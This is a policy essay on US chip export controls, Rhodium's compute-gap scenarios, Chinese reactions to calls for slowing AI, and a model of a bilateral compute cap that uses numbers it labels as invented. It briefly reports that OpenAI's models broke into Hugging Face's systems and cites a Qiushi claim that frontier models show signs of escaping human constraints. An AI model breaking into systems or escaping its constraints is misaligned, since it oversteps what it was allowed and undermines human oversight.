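On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on renting American chips abroad. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify who is using their chips. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements because buyers might divert them. Previous export controls covered physical chips but not remote access, so Chinese companies could legally rent hardware they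 were not allowed to buy.

Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term and says it makes foreign factories harder for Chinese chip designers to use. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The rule could raise a compute ratio of 9 to 1 to 14 to 1 if Chinese customers lost all their rented chips, which make up over a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. The effect will depend on whether data centres identify their customers honestly and whether Washington keeps enforcing the rule. Trump left to meet Xi Jinping on the day of the announcement, and told reporters that he understood both sides of his administration's dispute over restricting chip sales.

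Congress may go further. A bill on remote access has passed the House. ABC News reports that Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

### Rhodium's scenarios and the price of an equal cap

Rhodium Group estimates how American policy could change the compute gap by 2030. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap also depends on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

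| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The gap depends about as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. A fivefold gap could result from lenient rules and slow Chinese production, or from strict rules and fast production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between lenient and strict rules is most likely, because of shifting influence within the White House and fears of Chinese retaliation.

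If the United States and China agreed in 2030 to limit each side's total compute to whatever China then had, the compute gap between them would determine how much of its lead the United States gave up. The third column of the next table converts that gap into months of American lead, using the formula from Pilz and colleagues and assuming that efficiency improves fourfold a year. The last column uses an α of 0.5.

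| Gap in 2030 | US compute given up | Lead from compute that the cap would remove | Advantage in research speed that the cap would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 67% | 10 months | 1.7 times |
| 5 to 1 | 80% | 14 months | 2.2 times |
| 17 to 1 | 94% | 25 months | 4.1 times |

The estimates in months are probably too high, since the formula also overestimates today's lag. The relative loss is more reliable. By this measure, an equal cap would reduce the US lead by about two and a half times as much at a gap of 17 as at a gap of 3.

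Strict controls thus widen the gap, which gives the United States more room to slow down alone but means it would give up more under an equal cap. Under lenient controls, the United States would give up less by accepting an equal cap and would need the cap more, because its smaller lead would leave less room to slow down alone. A percentage cap would avoid this conflict for Washington.

The 3-to-1 scenario may overstate China's strength, because part of China's compute would sit in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could cut off access to it. If an equal cap counted those chips against America's limit, the United States would have to shut down even more of its own compute.

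A gap of 17 carries a different danger, which is that it might provoke China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. The compute ratio doesn't capture this risk, though the risk is speculative because it depends on decisions nobody has made.

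Rhodium's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much time controls could gain. If America's own stock is the same in both scenarios, strict controls would leave China in 2030 with 60 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have if its chip production grows quickly, and 29 per cent if it grows slowly. With an α of 0.5, Chinese research would then fall behind its own schedule by about three to five and a half months each year. Controls at that strength would take one to two years to gain the five extra months needed for a one-year American slowdown, and three to six years to gain the 17 months needed for a two-year slowdown. That roughly fits the three to five years over which Amodei expects controls to widen the lead. It is far too slow to prevent the dangerous swarm that he fears could arrive within six to 12 months, so a slowdown in time to do that would have to rely on the lead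 the United States already has.

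## China's response to limits on AI development

Any cap that binds both countries needs China's agreement as well as America's. Chinese leaders said repeatedly in 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but in their main public statements they proposed neither a slowdown nor a limit on compute. Commentators in state media were more hostile and described the American debate over the pace of AI development as an attempt to hold China back.

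### Official statements

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI. Guo wanted all countries to promote open and inclusive development, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article. The reply leaves open whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to the United States.

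Xi Jinping had given a fuller account of China's position in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and ended by urging countries to keep refining their measures against "loss of control". *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026), a translation with comments by a Carnegie Endowment scholar of Chinese AI policy, describes the closing language as significantly stronger than normal. But Chinese policy documents use "loss of control" in several senses, including a state's loss of control over its own technology, so the phrase doesn't always mean what American safety researchers mean by it.

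The same speech encouraged open source and rapid innovation. Xi also warned against "new historical injustice in AI", which Sheehan connects to China's view that missing the industrial revolution left it weak and easily victimised. A treaty that fixed each country's present share of compute would be hard to reconcile with that view. An equal cap would fit the view better, though the developing countries Xi was addressing have far less compute than either power.

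Beijing's technical guidance has moved closer to American concerns about AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that a recent Chinese safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. China may also restrict foreign access to its open models, according to media reports discussed in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. It is unclear whether officials fear the models themselves or the loss of valuable know-how. In either case, the restrictions would limit the release of models, not the compute used to develop them.

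### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published a much starker warning. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a forum post on Chinese reactions, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

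The essay, republished on Qiushi's website (求是网) as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), doesn't call for a slowdown. It proposes safety red lines, but also room for companies to experiment and freedom for each country to choose how it governs AI. Qing Yuan would supply developing countries with computing power. Cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings, and move to harder ones as trust grew. A compute treaty would do nearly the opposite, starting with one of the most sensitive subjects and requiring intrusive inspections from the outset.

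Qing Yuan blames repeated rounds of unilateral export controls for destroying trust between the major powers and stalling cooperation on military AI, open source and joint risk assessment. Amodei regards chip controls as a condition for slowing down safely, but Qing Yuan sees them as a reason China and the United States can't cooperate on safety at all.

An essay in Qiushi carries more weight than a newspaper interview, but it isn't a negotiating position, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. An earlier commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), was closer to ordinary policy. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Zhong asked who should take the blame if AI got out of control. Zhong wanted leading companies to proceed prudently and build in guardrails, but insisted on speeding up governance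 rather than refusing to develop AI.

### Commentators, scholars and lab leaders

The experts in the Global Times article were less diplomatic than Guo. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, called the talk of slowing down a way to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, and said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the companies needed an excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans habitually think in zero-sum terms and expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

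These experts have a point about Amodei's plan, which openly aims to preserve and extend the American lead. Their argument is weaker against a cap that limits both countries to the same amount of compute, because the United States would have to give up most of its advantage.

Some Chinese scholars distrust arms control as a model. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, Su and Jia, 2025) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons overlook how differently the two technologies work, and that a Cold War framework leaves out every country except the two rivals. The second objection applies directly to a bilateral cap, because many of the chips that Chinese companies use are in Southeast Asia. The history of US–Soviet arms control may also put Chinese negotiators off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to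 a counterpart in Beijing, who answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Chinese lab leaders mostly want to go faster. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the success of China's open models. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical route to human-level AI, while acknowledging that it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up, Thorbecke reports.

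A widening compute gap could make China more or less willing to accept limits. It makes an equal cap more valuable to China, because the cap would stop America's compute advantage from growing. But it also gives Chinese labs a reason to distrust any pause that begins while they are behind.

None of these officials, scholars or executives gives efficiency as a reason to accept or refuse a compute cap. The commentator Zhou Li comes closest in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), which praises Chinese developers for combining high efficiency, low prices and open models, and says that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Zhou also reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint on AI. These claims could support an argument that China would do well under an equal cap, but Zhou doesn't make it, and presents efficiency as something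 China can share with the world. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, considers China's AI industry more resilient than America's but doesn't use this to argue for limits. The argument that efficient Chinese labs would win under a cap seems to come mainly from Americans.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately limited expectations by saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

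Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs points out that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The two leaders also disagreed in public. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

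The leaders did not announce a limit on training runs, research or chips at either meeting. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour it fully while training the largest model it can. An incident channel might help the two governments learn to share sensitive information, as a cap would require, but it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centres.

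The United States kept its chip controls throughout. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Permanent second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI development, which they call throttling, to encourage a mutual deal.

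China would have reason to refuse a percentage cap, because it would keep the compute ratio at 9 to 1. Throttling would change what China can expect without a deal. Rhodium Group projects that strict American controls would produce a 17-to-1 gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, so a guaranteed 9 to 1 would be an improvement. But if Chinese production grows quickly, the gap would be only 5 to 1, and China would do better to refuse the deal and endure the controls. The strength of the throttling threat therefore depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

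The threat of losing access to chips could also carry less weight if Chinese leaders think that good methods can largely replace them. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chip industry, although he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that already forgoes chips it could buy may not concede much to keep its access to them.

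Throttling can work as a bargaining tool only if the United States is willing to stop it. Amodei wants coordination on safety without looser export controls, which would leave Washington little to offer. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, it gains nothing by making a deal. The threat of throttling might also convince more people in Beijing that pacing AI development is really a way to contain China.

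### Four combinations of belief

The effect of efficiency on a negotiation depends on what each side believes, true or not. Suppose the two countries are considering an equal cap at China's present compute stock, 1 unit each. Each country believes one side's labs are more efficient, and each cares mainly about its relative standing, especially coming first.

The assumption about coming first is important because an equal cap narrows the gap by the same proportion whatever r is. Beliefs about efficiency therefore matter only because they determine which country each side expects to lead under the cap.

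Suppose both countries think that, without a cap, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of staying ahead and China has a 10 per cent chance of overtaking it. Under the cap, each expects the more efficient side to have a 70 per cent chance of leading. A country accepts the cap if:

change in its chance of leading + fear > other costs

Fear is the value a country places on reducing the risk of losing control of AI. The other drawbacks include inspections, lost revenue and the danger that the other side will cheat. One point is worth one percentage point in the chance of leading, and the other drawbacks total 30 points for each country. All these numbers are invented to show how the beliefs interact.

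| China thinks the more efficient side is | The US thinks the more efficient side is | Change in China's chance of leading | Change in America's chance of leading | Fear China needs | Fear the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | US | +60 | −20 | None | Over 50 |
| US | US | +20 | −20 | Over 10 | Over 50 |
| China | China | +60 | −60 | None | Over 90 |
| US | China | +20 | −60 | Over 10 | Over 90 |

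China is more willing to accept the cap if it believes its AI developers are more efficient than American ones, while the United States is less willing if it believes the same. A deal is therefore easiest to reach when each side thinks it is more efficient, because each then expects to do better than its rival at equal compute, and hardest when each thinks the other is more efficient.

Even in the easiest case, a United States that cared only about its standing would refuse an equal cap in every row, because it is ahead now and the cap can only reduce its chance of staying there. The cap improves China's chances in every row, but the United States needs a reason other than competition to accept it, and fear of losing control is the obvious one. If both countries' fear was worth 60 points, they could agree in the first two rows. If it was worth more than 90 points, they could agree in all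 four.

Fear can also reduce the value of leading, because a lead is worth little if nobody can control what the leader builds. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan accepts that the United States and China are in a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to race even if both would be better off slowing down. But he doubts that superintelligence would give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If leading were worth half as much, the United States would need over 40 points of fear instead of 50 to accept a deal if it thought its own labs were more efficient, and over 60 instead of 90 if it thought China's were. China would need slightly more fear than before if it thought American labs were more efficient, because catching up would also be worth less. With a little over 60 points of fear on each side, a deal would be possible in all four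 cases.

The Qiushi essay suggests that fear is growing in Beijing, but Chinese companies may feel it less. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually through robots and contact with the physical world. That expectation gives them less reason to fear a sudden, software-driven intelligence explosion, although Z.ai's plans show that some Chinese labs now take self-improvement seriously.

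China's level of fear matters most under a percentage cap. Such a cap would leave both countries' chances of leading roughly unchanged, so each would need over 30 points of fear to outweigh the cap's other drawbacks, whichever side it thought was more efficient. Under an equal cap, the United States would need more fear than that and China would need less, so the two governments would probably argue over the form of the cap even if both wanted one.

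Public statements suggest that the two countries may be nearer the hardest case than the easiest. Liang Wenfeng has complained that Chinese companies need more compute for the same results, while American opponents of a slowdown warn that China could soon take the lead. But a country can be close behind without being more efficient, and these statements may not reflect what either side believes.

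### Why efficiency is hard to verify

The comparisons with DeepSeek's models showed that outsiders have difficulty estimating efficiency when labs keep training figures secret and test scores overstate what models can do. A Chinese lab could also seem more efficient than it was by leaving smuggled or rented chips out of the compute total it reported.

Inspectors could solve part of this problem by watching a lab train a model on chips with tamper-proof meters and then testing the model on unpublished questions. This would show that the lab was at least that efficient, but not that it had nothing better, because it might have left its best methods out of the demonstration. China therefore couldn't use the test to prove that its labs were inefficient, which is what a worried American negotiator would want to know. A demonstration might also reveal the lab's methods, which would help American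 labs copy them.

With no reliable check, each government can make whichever claim suits its purpose:

| Country | Aim | Useful claim |
|---|---|---|
| China | Attract customers or discredit chip controls | Chinese labs are highly efficient |
| China | Obtain more chips | Chinese labs need more compute to keep up |
| China | Persuade the US to accept an equal cap | Chinese labs are no more efficient than American ones |
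| US | Show that chip controls work | Chinese labs can't make up for missing chips |
| US | Avoid an equal cap | Chinese labs would lead at equal compute |
| US | Persuade China to accept an equal cap | Chinese labs would do well at equal compute |

China can't easily pursue all its aims at once. A Chinese company that advertises its efficiency to customers gives American opponents of a cap an argument, and one that complains about shortages encourages supporters of chip controls. The United States has a similar difficulty, because the claim most likely to persuade China to accept a cap would alarm Congress. Negotiators should therefore discount officials' and companies' claims about efficiency, especially those that support the speaker's position on chips.

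A deal is easiest to reach if each side thinks its own labs are more efficient, but at least one side must be wrong. Training under the cap would probably show which over time, and the disappointed side would want to change the terms or leave. A looser first cap, such as 3 units, would reduce this risk because the United States would start ahead unless Chinese labs were more than three times as efficient. The two sides could then compare models trained under the cap before deciding whether to lower it.
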